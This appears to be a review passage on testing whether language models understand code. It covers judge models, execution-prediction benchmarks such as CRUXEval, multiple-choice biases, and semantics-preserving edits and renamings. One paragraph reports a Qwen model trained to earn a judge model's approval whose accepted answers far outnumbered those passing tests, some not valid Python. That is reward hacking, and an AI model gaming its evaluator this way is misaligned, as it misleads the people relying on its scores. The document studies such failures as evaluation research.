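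*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model will understand less than a person who writes equally well. The study used 13 language datasets covering dialogue, summaries, common sense and reading comprehension. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants each wrote answers, which other people judged, and each also tried to choose the right answer from a set of options. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote better answers than the human participants but was worse at choosing the right one. On 7 datasets, this was true of both models.

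The paradox is a claim about models relative to people, so a model can show it without choosing less accurately than it writes. In West and colleagues' image experiments, the systems that matched pictures to captions were more accurate than the one that drew the pictures. A small code model could also show the paradox while scoring higher at choosing answers than at writing them. Writing and choosing are scored on different scales, so the raw difference between the two scores means little without a human baseline, or a larger model as a stand-in.

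When GPT-4 had to pick the right summary of an article, it scored 100% against options on unrelated topics and 19% against subtly wrong ones. People stayed accurate with both. A model can evidently pass a recognition test by checking whether an option is on the right topic, so a test with only wrong options that are easy to rule out may reveal very little.

West and colleagues also asked each model about text it had just written, keeping only texts that people had judged correct. The models often made mistakes, and people who read the same texts answered more accurately. In one case GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned a single design. This test is useful for small models because the text is new, so they can't have memorised answers to questions about it. West and colleagues expect the paradox to be stronger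 in smaller models, but they tested only the two models.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, put the two abilities on one scale. A model answers the same question four times, with some randomness, and then chooses the best of its four answers. The generation score is the score of one of the four picked at random, and the discrimination score is that of the answer the model chose. The difference between them shows whether the model's choice was better than a random pick:

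$$\text{difference} = S_{\text{choosing}} - S_{\text{writing}}$$

Across 14 models and four tasks, choosing among a model's own answers was usually about as accurate as writing one, or less accurate. Choosing was significantly better in only two cases, both on trivia questions, by 3.2 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 2.1 for GPT-3.5. Small models did worst. The base version of LLaMA-2-7B got 37.1% of the trivia questions right when it wrote an answer, and 20.2% when it chose among its own answers. The strongest models mostly did better when choosing, but only very slightly. More worked examples in the prompt, or examples with explanations, didn't reliably help.

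A model may be able to judge its own work even if the difference is near zero, because its choice can't change the score when all four answers are right or all four are wrong. GPT-4 solved 93.6% of the mathematics problems with a single answer, which left little room for improvement. A better version of the test would count only questions for which the model wrote both right and wrong answers.

Jiang and colleagues found that easier alternatives help here too. When they replaced a model's wrong trivia answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, it became much better at choosing the right answer than at writing it. Two models were exceptions to the main result, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, which were trained partly to fill gaps in text instead of only to predict the next token. Flan-T5-XXL scored 5.8 points higher on trivia when choosing answers than when writing them. Training only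 on next-token prediction may therefore favour writing over judging, but these two models also differ from the others in their training data.

So the premise is doubtful for large models as well as small ones, and a model that fails to recognise its own correct answer didn't necessarily copy it from memory. The failure is still evidence against grounded understanding, because a model that can't tell a working revision from a broken one fails to detect a change in the code's behaviour, even if it wrote the working revision itself.

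### Telling correct code from slightly altered code

With code, an evaluator can easily make very hard distractors by changing a single operator or value in a correct program and running tests to confirm that it no longer works. The model then has to say whether a program is correct, or which of two programs is. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based entirely on judging solutions that others have written. Security researchers do something similar with pairs of vulnerable and patched programs, where the fix is the small change.

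A good set of items also includes harmless changes, so that it tests both requirements of grounded understanding. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) accompanies each of 332 correct functions with a mutated version, which contains a small planted fault, and a rewritten version that behaves the same. The study also found that missing context explained 32% of the cases it analysed in which a model approved a wrong function. In these cases, the function depended on other parts of the project that the model hadn't seen. An evaluator has to supply that code for the question to be fair.

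How the evaluator asks can reverse the result. Fedrushkov, He and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic vs. Structural Signals*, compared two ways of scoring a program with a language model and no tests. In one, the model acts as a judge and gives the program a mark. In the other, the evaluator asks nothing and instead computes the log-probability of the program, a measure of how likely the model would be to write that code for that task:

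$$\log P(\text{code} \mid \text{task}) = \sum_{t} \log P(\text{token}_t \mid \text{task}, \text{earlier tokens})$$

The judges, particularly the larger ones, did well on programs that models had written, and log-probability did worse. The judges failed to tell reference solutions from minimally mutated copies, while log-probability consistently favoured the original.

This suggests that a model can contain information about a small fault that its verdict doesn't reflect, but that information may not be about what the program does. The reference solutions come from HumanEval-X, a multilingual version of HumanEval, and have been public for years. A model could assign them a higher probability because it has seen them, or because the mutated code looks unusual, as `PYTHON_VERSIONS >=` does. To check, an evaluator could run the same comparison on new code and add harmless edits that look equally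 unusual. If log-probability falls as much for the harmless edits as for the faults, it is measuring familiarity.

Other judges do notice small faults. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026), four judge models estimated the probability that a program was correct, before and after an edit. Edits that broke the program lowered the estimate by 0.49 to 0.69 on average, and harmless edits lowered it by 0.004 to 0.092. The hardest fault to spot was a switch to a smaller integer type, which gives wrong results only for large numbers. It lowered Gemini's estimate by 0.22 and the other judges' estimates by 0.40 to 0.45. Because judges differ in their ability to notice small changes, an evaluator has to measure it for the model being used. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* reports that judges struggle on harder problems.

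Because of these weaknesses, a model is also a poor substitute for tests when scoring generated code. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) examines a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained to earn a strong judge model's approval. The trained model made 128 attempts at each of 421 problems. The judge accepted at least one attempt on 96.44% of the problems, but at least one attempt passed the tests on only 28.27%. Some of the answers the judge accepted were not valid Python. Allowing many attempts inflates the score further, because one mistaken approval is enough to count a problem as solved.

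### When a model fails the format

The main objection to multiple-choice tests is that a small model may know the answer and fail on the format. It has to keep track of which letter goes with which option, even when the order changes. Many models instead favour a particular letter or position. Strong models are affected too. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the verdicts of every code judge it tested were sensitive to the order of the answers.

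CodeReviewQA contains clear cases of this. For each model, Lin and colleagues report how often it chose its most common answer as the options were reordered. With four options, this figure can't be lower than 25%, and a model that always picks the same letter gets exactly 25%. On the easy location questions, the figure was 25.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 25.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Both models got every question wrong, but those results don't show how well they understand code. Lin and colleagues had meant to include only models well above the 25% minimum. The DeepSeek model also normally reasons at length before it answers, and the test allowed it only one token.

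The format can lower large models' scores too. Llama-3.1-70B scored 84.2% on easy solution questions, but 57.3% on the same questions when the prompt included two worked examples, and 66.6% when it was asked to think step by step.

This casts some doubt on the gap between Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and EXAONE-3.5-32B. The small model can handle letters in principle, since it gave its most frequent answer in 98.6% of orders on the change-type question, but it did so in only 44.5% on the easy solution questions. Requiring the right answer in all 24 orders is a harsh test for a model this inconsistent. Lin and colleagues don't report average accuracy over all orders, which would be a more lenient score, but their figures put limits on it. A model can't pick the right answer more often than its most frequent one, so Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averaged at most 44.5%. EXAONE-3.5-32B was right in every order on 78.8%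 of the questions, so it averaged at least that. The gap is therefore at least 34 points under either scoring rule. On the easy location questions, the same reasoning guarantees a gap of only about one point, and on the hard ones it guarantees none.

These limits account for the strict scoring but not for the multiple-choice format, because a preference for certain letters would also lower the small model's average. An evaluator can remove much of that effect by rotating the options. With k options, k rotations put every option under every letter once, so a four-option question needs 4 runs instead of one for each of the 24 possible orders.

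It also helps to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters, instead of waiting for it to write one. This avoids losing answers to stray text, and it allows the evaluator to cancel a letter preference. Suppose that the log-probability of a letter is the sum of a part that depends on the option's content, $c_i$, and a part that depends only on the letter, $b_j$, plus a constant shared by all options in that run. Averaged over the rotations, the score of option i is

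$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(c_i + b_j) = c_i + \bar{b}$$

again up to a shared constant. The average letter effect $\bar{b}$ is the same for every option, so the option with the highest average is the one whose content the model prefers. The cancellation is only approximate if the letter preference changes with the question.

An evaluator could avoid option letters by comparing the probabilities of the option texts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues warn that this can favour fluent text. With code, it would tend to favour the most ordinary-looking option, the same problem log-probability has with mutated programs.

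Average accuracy still includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/k. Solving for s gives the correction for guessing:

$$s = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

In an invented example, a model picks the right answer to 60 of 200 four-option questions regardless of the order of the options, and picks A on the other 140. With the options in their original order, A happens to be right for 70 of those 140, so the model gets 130 questions right, or 65%. The correction turns this into (0.65 − 0.25)/0.75, or 53%, which is far too high because the model's guesses aren't spread evenly across the options. After rotation, the model is right in one of the four orders on each of the 140 questions. Its average accuracy is (60 + 35)/200, or 47.5%, and its corrected score is (0.475 − 0.25)/0.75 = 30%,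 which matches the 60 questions it gets right in every order.

Counting only the questions that the model gets right in every order also gives 30% here. This scoring method, which CodeReviewQA also uses, already excludes lucky guesses, so correcting for guessing again would wrongly reduce the score to about 7%.

Neither method removes a shortcut based on the content of the options. A model that can rule out two absurd options and guess between the others will still look better than it should after the correction. On CodeReviewQA's change-type question, a rule that always answers "modify" ignores both the code and the comment, but it gives the same answer in every order and scores 80.1%, or 70% after the correction. For such questions, the evaluator should make each answer correct equally often, or compare the model with the best rule that ignores the code.

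## Asking a model to predict what a program does

A multiple-choice question always contains the right answer, so a model can sometimes find it by ruling out the other options. Execution prediction takes the options away. In output prediction, the model receives a function and an input and has to state the exact value that the function returns. In input prediction, it receives the function and an output and has to find an input that produces it. The evaluator checks either answer by running the program. Take this function:

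```python
def sort_descending(nums):
    for i in range(len(nums) - 1):
        if nums[i] < nums[i + 1]:
            nums[i], nums[i + 1] = nums[i + 1], nums[i]
    return nums
```

Given [2, 1, 3], the loop compares 2 with 1 and leaves them in place, then compares 1 with 3 and swaps them, so the function returns [2, 3, 1]. A reader who relied on the function's name would answer [3, 2, 1]. A reader who recognised bubble sort, which repeats this pass until the list is in order, would give the same answer if they missed that this version makes only one pass.

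Some inputs can't distinguish a model that traces the code from one that guesses from the function's name. A single pass is enough to sort [1, 3, 2], for example, so both would answer correctly. Input prediction has a similar weakness. If the required output is [3, 2, 1], then [1, 3, 2] is a correct answer, but so is [3, 2, 1] itself, which a model could copy from the question.

### CRUXEval and the distilled models

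*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most later studies reuse. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and its output. The open model Code Llama 34B wrote the candidate functions, and Gu and colleagues kept short ones without heavy arithmetic, which they thought a good programmer could work out mentally in about a minute.

Every function is named `f`, but the variable names can still be misleading. One function takes two strings, `prefix` and `s`, and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`, which removes `s` from the front of `prefix`. When `prefix` is "hymi" and `s` is "hymifulhxhzpnyihyf", `prefix` doesn't start with `s`, so the function returns "hymi" unchanged. GPT-4 answered "fulhxhzpnyihyf", which would be right if the function removed `prefix` from the front of `s`, as the names suggest.

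In early 2024, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted 63% of program outputs correctly when it answered at once, and about 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Those scores are long out of date, but the study's comparison of Code Llama 34B with two models built from it is still useful. The two models, WizardCoder 34B and Phind 34B, were trained further on the outputs of OpenAI's stronger models. The study reports that both beat Code Llama 34B by more than 20 points on HumanEval, although the scores it quotes for WizardCoder, 53.7% before the extra training and 73.2% after, differ by 19.5. Neither was significantly better than Code Llama 34B at execution prediction. Among StarCoder, Mistral, Code Llama and DeepSeek's base models, those with higher HumanEval scores also tended to do better at execution prediction.

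Training on a stronger model's answers can therefore improve the code a model writes without improving its ability to follow code. It is unclear how much of the HumanEval gain came from training material that resembled HumanEval. All three models have 34 billion parameters, so the comparison also doesn't show the effect of size. Phi-1, with 1.3 billion, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval and was among the worst at execution prediction, but it was both small and distilled, so its result can't separate the effects of size and distillation.

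Distillation does sometimes transfer the ability to predict execution. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested small models before and after training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that reasons at length before it answers. Llama 3.1 8B's score on CRUXEval's output questions rose from 36.4% to 64.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rose from 34.9% to 65.1%. Distillation probably worked here because R1's outputs contain worked reasoning, which teaches the small model to work through problems step by step.

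### Where small models stand

Spiess and colleagues also gave each model ten new inputs for each of 684 CRUXEval functions. The table shows part of their results, in percent. The last column is the share of functions for which the model got all ten right.

| Model | Original input | New inputs, average | Every new input right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 38.5 | 37.5 | 4.4 |
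| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 40.9 | 41.8 | 16.8 |
| OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron, 7B | 46.2 | 43.3 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 65.1 | 62.6 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8 | 96.6 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1 | 79.6 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1 | 99.4 | 97.2 |

The small models did about as well on new inputs as on the published ones, so memorised answers don't explain their scores. The last column, which shows the share of functions where a model got all ten inputs right, is more informative. The distilled 7B model did this for 27.3% of functions. If its mistakes fell at random, the figure would be about 1% (0.626 to the tenth power), so it can evidently follow some functions reliably and others hardly at all. The two other 7B models have nearly the same average, but Qwen2.5-Instruct got all ten inputs right for almost four times as many functions as Nemotron.

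GPT-5.2 scored almost 20 points lower on the new inputs than on the original ones, as it would if it were recalling published answers. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, its score on the original inputs fell to 76.2%, level with its score on the new ones. The prompt also matters for programs that crash. With the standard CRUXEval prompt, which contains no mention of errors, GPT-5.2 recognised only 14.8% of the inputs that caused one. Allowing an error as the answer and including one example raised this to 80.6%.

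Very small models can fail to give an answer at all. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B scored 1.0% on a 200-question sample of CRUXEval, against 7.0% for the matching base model, but it left a placeholder instead of a value in 98.8% of cases. Evaluators should count such replies separately from wrong values.

HumanEval's own problems allow a more direct comparison with code generation. In *CoCoNUT*, Beger and Dutta (2025) gave models the reference solutions and asked them to list, in order, the line numbers that Python would execute for each test input. A function's name helps little with this task. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got every trace right for 0% of the 161 problems when it answered directly and 1.9% when it reasoned first. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 32.7% and 26.1%, respectively. These figures probably understate how well the small models can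 follow a program's execution, because listing line numbers is an unfamiliar task with a strict format, and some replies scored zero for including other text.

Beger and Dutta also checked whether the problems that were hard for Llama 3.1 70B to write code for were also hard for it to trace. The model solved 80.4% of HumanEval, but the correlation between the two difficulty rankings was effectively zero (between −0.09 and 0.06), so at least for this model, success at writing a solution did not predict success at tracing one.

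Short programs can also hide differences between models. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them from programming contests. Each case has one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a long run. For the long run, the model must also give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it. In one case, the short run makes five passes through the loop and the long run makes 1,002.

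With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.0% on short runs and Qwen3.8-27B scored 82.0%. The gap of 11 points grew to 33 on the output of long runs, and to 49 on the values inside the loop, where they scored 65.5% and 16.5%. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B scored 12.2% even on short runs. Longer runs can also involve larger numbers and different branches, so the inputs differ in more than length. Qwen3.8-27B broke the required answer format in 429 of its 1,598 replies, compared with 18 of 1,600 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Correct answers counted anyway, but it is unclear whether some replies had been cut short. At 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B was the smallest model with a stated size, so it is still unknown how models under 10 billion would do.

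Training can improve execution prediction in a small model without making it better at repairs. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Code World Model (CWM). Adding step-by-step records of Python runs to its training raised its CRUXEval output score from 44.6% to 73.9%. Its repair score on SWE-bench Verified was 18.6% without the records and 18.4% with them. WizardCoder had shown the opposite pattern, improving at writing code but not at predicting what it does, so a test of one skill can't replace a test of the other.

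*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and CWM both to solve contest problems and to predict program outputs, then tested how well they predicted the outputs of their own solutions. It concludes that models can reliably predict how their own code behaves, although CWM was somewhat less accurate after joint training than after training on prediction alone.

Some mistakes have little to do with program logic. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that CWM reached 85.0% on CRUXEval's output questions, and that strings made up 46% of the answers but 73% of its wrong predictions. Language models read text in chunks that often span several characters, which makes it hard for them to count or remove single letters. Gu and colleagues suspected that this also caused some of GPT-4's errors. Reporting scores by output type would separate this weakness from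 failures to follow the program.

### Deleting lines to test the test

An evaluator can also measure how far a test rewards recognising familiar functions. Štorek and colleagues did this by deleting lines from the program and asking the same question again. If the model still gives the output of the complete function, it can't have got it by following all the code. They define a function's sensitivity as the average share of accuracy that the model loses:

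$$\text{sensitivity}(C) = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{C' \in I}\frac{R(C) - R(C')}{R(C) + \varepsilon}$$

Here C is the complete function, I is the set of versions with lines missing, R is the model's accuracy, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value near 1 means the model needs the whole function.

Štorek and colleagues removed every possible combination of lines from the CRUXEval functions, which gave 71,994 incomplete versions. When they ran these in Python as a reference, accuracy fell by 76 percentage points with one line deleted and was close to zero once more than 20% of the lines were missing. The ten language models lost far less accuracy. With half the lines missing, their accuracy fell by 59.74% on output prediction and 44.15% on input prediction, so a model that predicted half the outputs correctly from complete functions would still get about a fifth right. Accuracy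 fell more slowly for the smaller models than for most of the larger ones, which suggests that the smaller models relied less on the specific code.

However, Python's output is too strict a standard for judging a model's answer about a program with a missing line. Without its last line, `sort_descending` returns `None`, but a sensible reader would assume that the author meant to return the list. A model that infers a missing line from the lines around it has used the code, and perhaps understood it. The deletion test therefore shows that models can answer many CRUXEval questions from part of the program, but not that they ignore the rest when they have it.

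In SemTrace, Štorek and colleagues' own test, each function sets the elements of a list to the input plus or minus arbitrary numbers, in lines such as `arr[0] = x - 43`. The lines come in random order. If one is missing, the model can't infer its number from the others and has to guess among 200 possibilities. The table compares small and large models on complete functions, in percent.

| Model | CRUXEval, output prediction | SemTrace |
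|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 46.6 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.8 | 87.1 |

The gap between the two Qwen models is 15 points on CRUXEval and 63 on SemTrace. Familiar patterns may have helped the small model on CRUXEval. But SemTrace also requires several correct sums in a row, and a small model could follow every line of code and still get a sum wrong. Testing it on the same sums without the code would show whether arithmetic is the problem. Size alone doesn't guarantee a high score, since Gemma 3 27B scored only 12.3%.

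### Changing what a familiar program does

Another approach keeps the program complete and changes its behaviour. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, made one small edit per program, such as turning `<` into `<=` or `continue` into `break`. They kept an edited version only if it ran without error and gave a different output on the same input. When several versions qualified, they chose the one whose executed lines were most similar to the original's, so that the two programs were about equally complex.

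They then counted how often a model shown the edited program gave the original program's output, which they call reversion. Reversion is stronger evidence of pattern matching than an ordinary mistake, because a tracing error would rarely produce that same value. They left out true-or-false outputs, where a tracing error could easily match the original output. The table gives results, in percent, for 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, that GPT-4o had written with descriptive names.

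| Model | Original: correct | Edited: correct | Edited: reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 85.4 | 31.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 94.1 | 58.7 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 100.0 | 95.7 | 3.0 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-Coder-7B gave the original function's answer more often than the correct one. The first four models reverted to the original function's answer even though they had worked examples in the prompt and wrote out their reasoning, which gave them a chance to trace the code.

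To check whether the edits simply made programs harder, Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 100 list functions that no model was likely to have seen, each assembled at random from a small set of operations. The edits made almost no difference on these functions. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 61.6% on the originals and 58.1% on the edited versions, with reversion below 5%. The drop on common functions therefore comes from their familiarity.

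A larger model doesn't necessarily revert much less often. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reverted almost as often as the 7B version, and its better score on edited programs came mostly from making fewer other mistakes. QwQ-32B, which is the same size but was trained in long reasoning, hardly reverted at all. The study included no small reasoning model, so it doesn't establish whether the same training would remove the fault in a 7B model.

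The effect also appears on problems from after a model's training cutoff, where familiar templates can still help. GPT-4o scored 89.4% on the original solutions to such contest problems and 79.6% on the edited ones. The next section covers edits to these benchmarks that leave behaviour unchanged, which test the other half of grounded understanding.

### Giving familiar operators new meanings

An evaluator can also change the rules of the language without changing the program's structure. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) call their version of this test PrEx in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. The prompt contains the grammar of a small C-like language, formal rules for what each construct does, and a program. The model decides whether the program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, names the rule the program breaks.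 It doesn't have to predict the program's output.

The test has 491 valid programs, each with five faulty versions: a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. Random answers score about 17%. In one condition, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracts and `*` divides. The programs are changed to match, so `3045 * 0` is a division by zero. In another condition, unfamiliar symbols replace the operators and keywords. The table shows percent accuracy on short programs written by people, for models that reasoned before answering and received the rules in one of two formal notations.

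| Model | Usual meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 32 | 25 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 69 | 49 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 94 | 76 | 54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 99 | 79 | 77 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 99 | 79 | 91 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models rely on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given. The best support comes from the condition with exchanged meanings, where using the learned meanings gives a definite wrong answer. Five of the six models lost 18 to 20 percentage points of accuracy there. A model that missed every division by zero and got everything else right would lose about 17, since each kind of program makes up a sixth of the test. The study reports lower accuracy on division by zero in this condition, so much of the loss may come from how models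 handle those programs.

Unfamiliar symbols have no earlier meaning for a model to revert to, so a drop in performance on them may only reflect the difficulty of a new notation. Some errors also come from the scoring. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter model correctly diagnosed a remainder by zero but cited the neighbouring rule number, so its answer was marked wrong.

PrEx requires much less tracing than CRUXEval because most of the planted errors are visible without running anything, so it tests whether a model applies stated rules. As on CodeReviewQA, models of similar size scored very differently. With the usual meanings, Ministral 3 3B did far better than the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

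### Asking whether an output fits

Some models can't write out an answer because they only sort inputs into classes. To include them, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned output prediction into a yes/no question. The model sees a Python program, an input and an output, and decides whether the program would produce that output. Each wrong output is one that the same program gives for a different input, so it resembles the correct output and a model can't reject it just for being the wrong type of value.

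GPT-OSS 120B was the most accurate model on 12,563 test cases, at 96.0%. UniXcoder, a compact model from 2022, came second with 81.5%, ahead of Mistral Small 24B (74.4%), Llama 3.3 70B (73.8%) and Phi-4 (73.3%). CodeLlama 13B scored 50.6%, about the same as random guessing.

This ranking doesn't show that UniXcoder understands programs better than a model with 70 billion parameters. UniXcoder had trained on 148,243 examples of this task, while the large language models received only a prompt. The test problems were different from the training problems, so it hadn't memorised the answers, but it could learn which outputs usually go with which inputs. For example, longer inputs may tend to produce longer outputs. Simpler networks with the same training scored between 50% and 54%, so the most obvious cues weren't enough. A stronger model may still find subtler ones.

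Training also teaches a model how often to answer yes. Half the outputs in the test were correct. The precision and recall that Mächtle and colleagues list for the prompted models match the accuracy figures only if the two columns are swapped. With that correction, Llama 3.3 70B accepted just 51% of the correct outputs, but 93% of the outputs it accepted were correct. Its main error was rejecting correct outputs, which a few labelled examples might have fixed. A fair comparison would give both models the same training examples, then test them on edited programs like those of Yang and colleagues, where the usual pairing of inputs and outputs no longer holds.

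## Rewriting a program without changing its behaviour

The edits in the previous section changed what a program does, so the right answer changed too. Testing the second requirement of grounded understanding takes edits that change a program's text but not its behaviour. The evaluator asks a question about a program, makes such an edit, checks that the behaviour is the same, and asks the question again. Since the right answer hasn't changed, a model that gives two different answers must be wrong at least once.

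### Five edits and how to check them

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) use five edits: renaming variables, mirroring comparisons, swapping the two branches of an if–else statement, converting `for` loops to `while` loops, and unrolling loops, which means taking the last one or two passes out of a loop and writing them out after it. They apply one edit at a time, but the example below, adapted from theirs, combines all five.

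```python
# before
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        else:
            total -= 1
    return total

# after
def f(nums):
    uoWI = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(nums) - 1:
        n = nums[i]
        if not 0 == n % 2:
            uoWI -= 1
        else:
            uoWI += n
        i += 1
    if i < len(nums):
        n = nums[i]
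        if not 0 == n % 2:
            uoWI -= 1
        else:
            uoWI += n
    return uoWI
```

Both versions add up the even numbers and subtract 1 for each odd one, so both return 4 for [1, 2, 3, 4].

An evaluator can check a renaming without running the code. Shen and colleagues parse both versions into syntax trees, which represent a program's grammatical structure, and confirm that the trees differ only in the renamed identifiers. They don't rename anything defined outside the snippet, because the code would then refer to something else.

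The other four edits change the tree, so researchers usually run the edited program to check it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska keep it only if it passes all the benchmark's assertions. This check is enough for a question about the output for an input they ran, but not for a question about every input, such as whether a function has a security flaw, because the two versions might differ on an untested input. Loop conversion is especially easy to get wrong. If the original loop contains a `continue`, the new `while` loop can skip the line that advances its counter and never end.

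### Counting changed answers

Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can miss most of the edit's effect. In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) gave two open models short descriptions of hardware circuits and asked them to state formally the exact condition under which each assignment in the code happens. A scoring program accepted any condition logically equivalent to the right one. Aditi then renamed the signals to neutral placeholders, reversed the order of conditions joined by "and" or "or", or added redundant parentheses.

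Let N be the number of questions, B the number that the model answered correctly before the edit, L the number of those that it then got wrong, and G the number that it got right only after the edit. Two measures follow:

$$\text{lost share} = \frac{L}{B} \qquad\qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{L+G}{N}$$

DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion at a time, answered 159 of 295 questions correctly (53.9%) with the original names and 188 (63.7%) with placeholders. The renaming seems to have helped overall, but while the model gained 60 correct answers, it lost 31. It therefore lost 19.5% of its originally correct answers (the lost share), and 30.8% of all its answers changed between right and wrong (the flip rate). Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 68.8% under renaming, yet it lost 10.2% of its correct answers. Redundant parentheses caused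 the largest losses, with lost shares of 21.8% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 27.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. These figures are imprecise because the 295 questions come from only 40 programs. The 95% interval for the 19.5% lost share runs from 8.8% to 30.6%.

A high flip rate shows that a model's answers are unstable, but not why. A model that is unsure of an answer may change it after any change to the prompt, even one unrelated to the code. An evaluator can measure this background rate by slightly rewording the instructions and asking again about the same program. If clearly more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, that is more informative than a high flip rate, because random instability would cause both changes at similar rates in a model that is right about half the time.

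### Anonymous and misleading names

Renaming is the best edit for detecting a shortcut because it leaves every step of the computation in place. Face/Off, a renaming framework from Shen and colleagues (September 2026), compares a function's original names with two main kinds of replacement: anonymous placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, which carry almost no information, and misleading names taken from an unrelated "donor" function. Names similar to the originals usually did less damage than either.

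The study used four tasks: judging whether a description fits a function, finding the function that matches a search query, summarising a function in one sentence, and completing a partly written HumanEval solution without the problem description. The large models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA3-70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all several generations old at the time. The small models had up to 1.3 billion parameters and received extra training for the search and summary tasks.

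The search score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right function, multiplied by 100. CodeBERT, a small model from 2020, scored 93 with the original names, 73 with anonymous ones and 37 with misleading ones. GraphCodeBERT, which adds information about how values pass between variables, did somewhat better on the renamed code, scoring 80 with anonymous names and 46 with misleading ones. OpenAI's commercial Text-embedding-3 scored 72 and 47, so it was hardly more robust than the small models.

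On code completion, anonymous names lowered pass@1 by at most 6% of its original value, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with them. Misleading names lowered pass@1 by 17% to 34%.

Summary scores also fell, but they are poor evidence. The metric counts words shared with a human-written summary, and removing the names removes many of those words from the code. A model can evidently get most of its score from a jumbled list of words. When Shen and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each function into random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's score fell from 18.75 to 15.04, close to its score with anonymous names (14.97).

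### Why the direction of the errors matters

Accuracy can fall after a renaming because the model has lost useful information, because the code looks unfamiliar, or because the new names break into awkward tokens. None of these explanations predicts which wrong answer the model will give. A model that follows the names, however, should describe the donor function. Only the names link the edited code to the donor, so a shift in the model's answers towards a description of the donor is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy.

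To look for this, Shen and colleagues changed the description task so that the model chose between the correct description and the donor's, instead of judging one description. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on both versions.

| Model | Judging: original | Judging: anonymous | Judging: misleading | Choosing: original | Choosing: anonymous | Choosing: misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
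| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 67.6 | 57.2 | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 94.0 | 87.6 | 70.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 85.3 | 73.1 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 79.7 | 67.9 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

(The paper also gives GPT-3.5-turbo's score for judging with anonymous names as 71.5%.)

Three of the four models still chose the right description almost every time when the names were anonymous, so the code itself contained enough information to identify it. The same three lost 20 to 25 points when the names were misleading.

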